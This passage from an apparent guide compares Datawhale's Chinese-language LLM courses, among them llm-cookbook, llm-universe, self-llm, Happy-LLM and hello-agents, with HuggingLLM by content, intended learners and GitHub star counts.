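llm-cookbook is the closest in age and content. Its first part is Datawhale's version of a short course by Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Isa Fulford of OpenAI. As 李 summarises it, the course covers writing prompts and using them to summarise, classify, translate and expand texts. *LLM Introductory Tutorial Chinese Version* adds that the series goes on to complete systems and to LangChain, a library for connecting models to documents and other tools. Readers who are comfortable in English can take the original courses. Exercises from 2023 are likely to need the same repairs as HuggingLLM's.

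llm-universe is probably the better choice for someone who wants to finish one useful application. According to SourcePulse's *llm-universe*, which counted 11,952 stars in February 2026, learners connect to models from OpenAI, Baidu, iFlytek and Zhipu and use LangChain to build the assistant. HuggingLLM does the same kind of document search with less help from libraries, so its learners see each step. It also covers classification in more depth.

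People who want to work on models rather than call them have more courses to choose from. self-llm suits those who want to run an existing model on their own machine. Ecosyste.ms recorded 15,430 stars for it in May 2025, and the count had roughly doubled to 31,200 by July 2026.

Datawhale's *Happy-LLM* goes further into training. Its page offers a free PDF and two versions of a model with 215 million parameters, roughly twice the size of GPT-1. Although a later chapter covers evaluation and document search, which are also in HuggingLLM, the founders of Happy-LLM say they started it for learners who had finished self-llm and wanted to understand more.

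Happy-LLM had 32,000 stars on GitHub in July 2026. HelloGitHub's undated listing, *LLM Principles and Practice Tutorial from Scratch*, gives about 35,200. That count is probably later, since the total was still rising by 8 to 28 stars a day.

Datawhale's most popular project is now hello-agents, which is about programs in which a model chooses its own steps and uses tools such as web search. It had 65,500 stars on Datawhale's GitHub page in July 2026, and contributors were still changing it that month. HuggingLLM was not among the six most popular projects. HuggingLLM's ordering bot is a simple preparation for learning about agents, but the program follows a fixed loop and the model can only generate replies.

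Datawhale also has deepagents-in-action, which teaches more advanced agents with LangChain and a related library, LangGraph. Beginners who would rather describe a program to an AI tool than write the code could try easy-vibe, a 2026 course on doing this.
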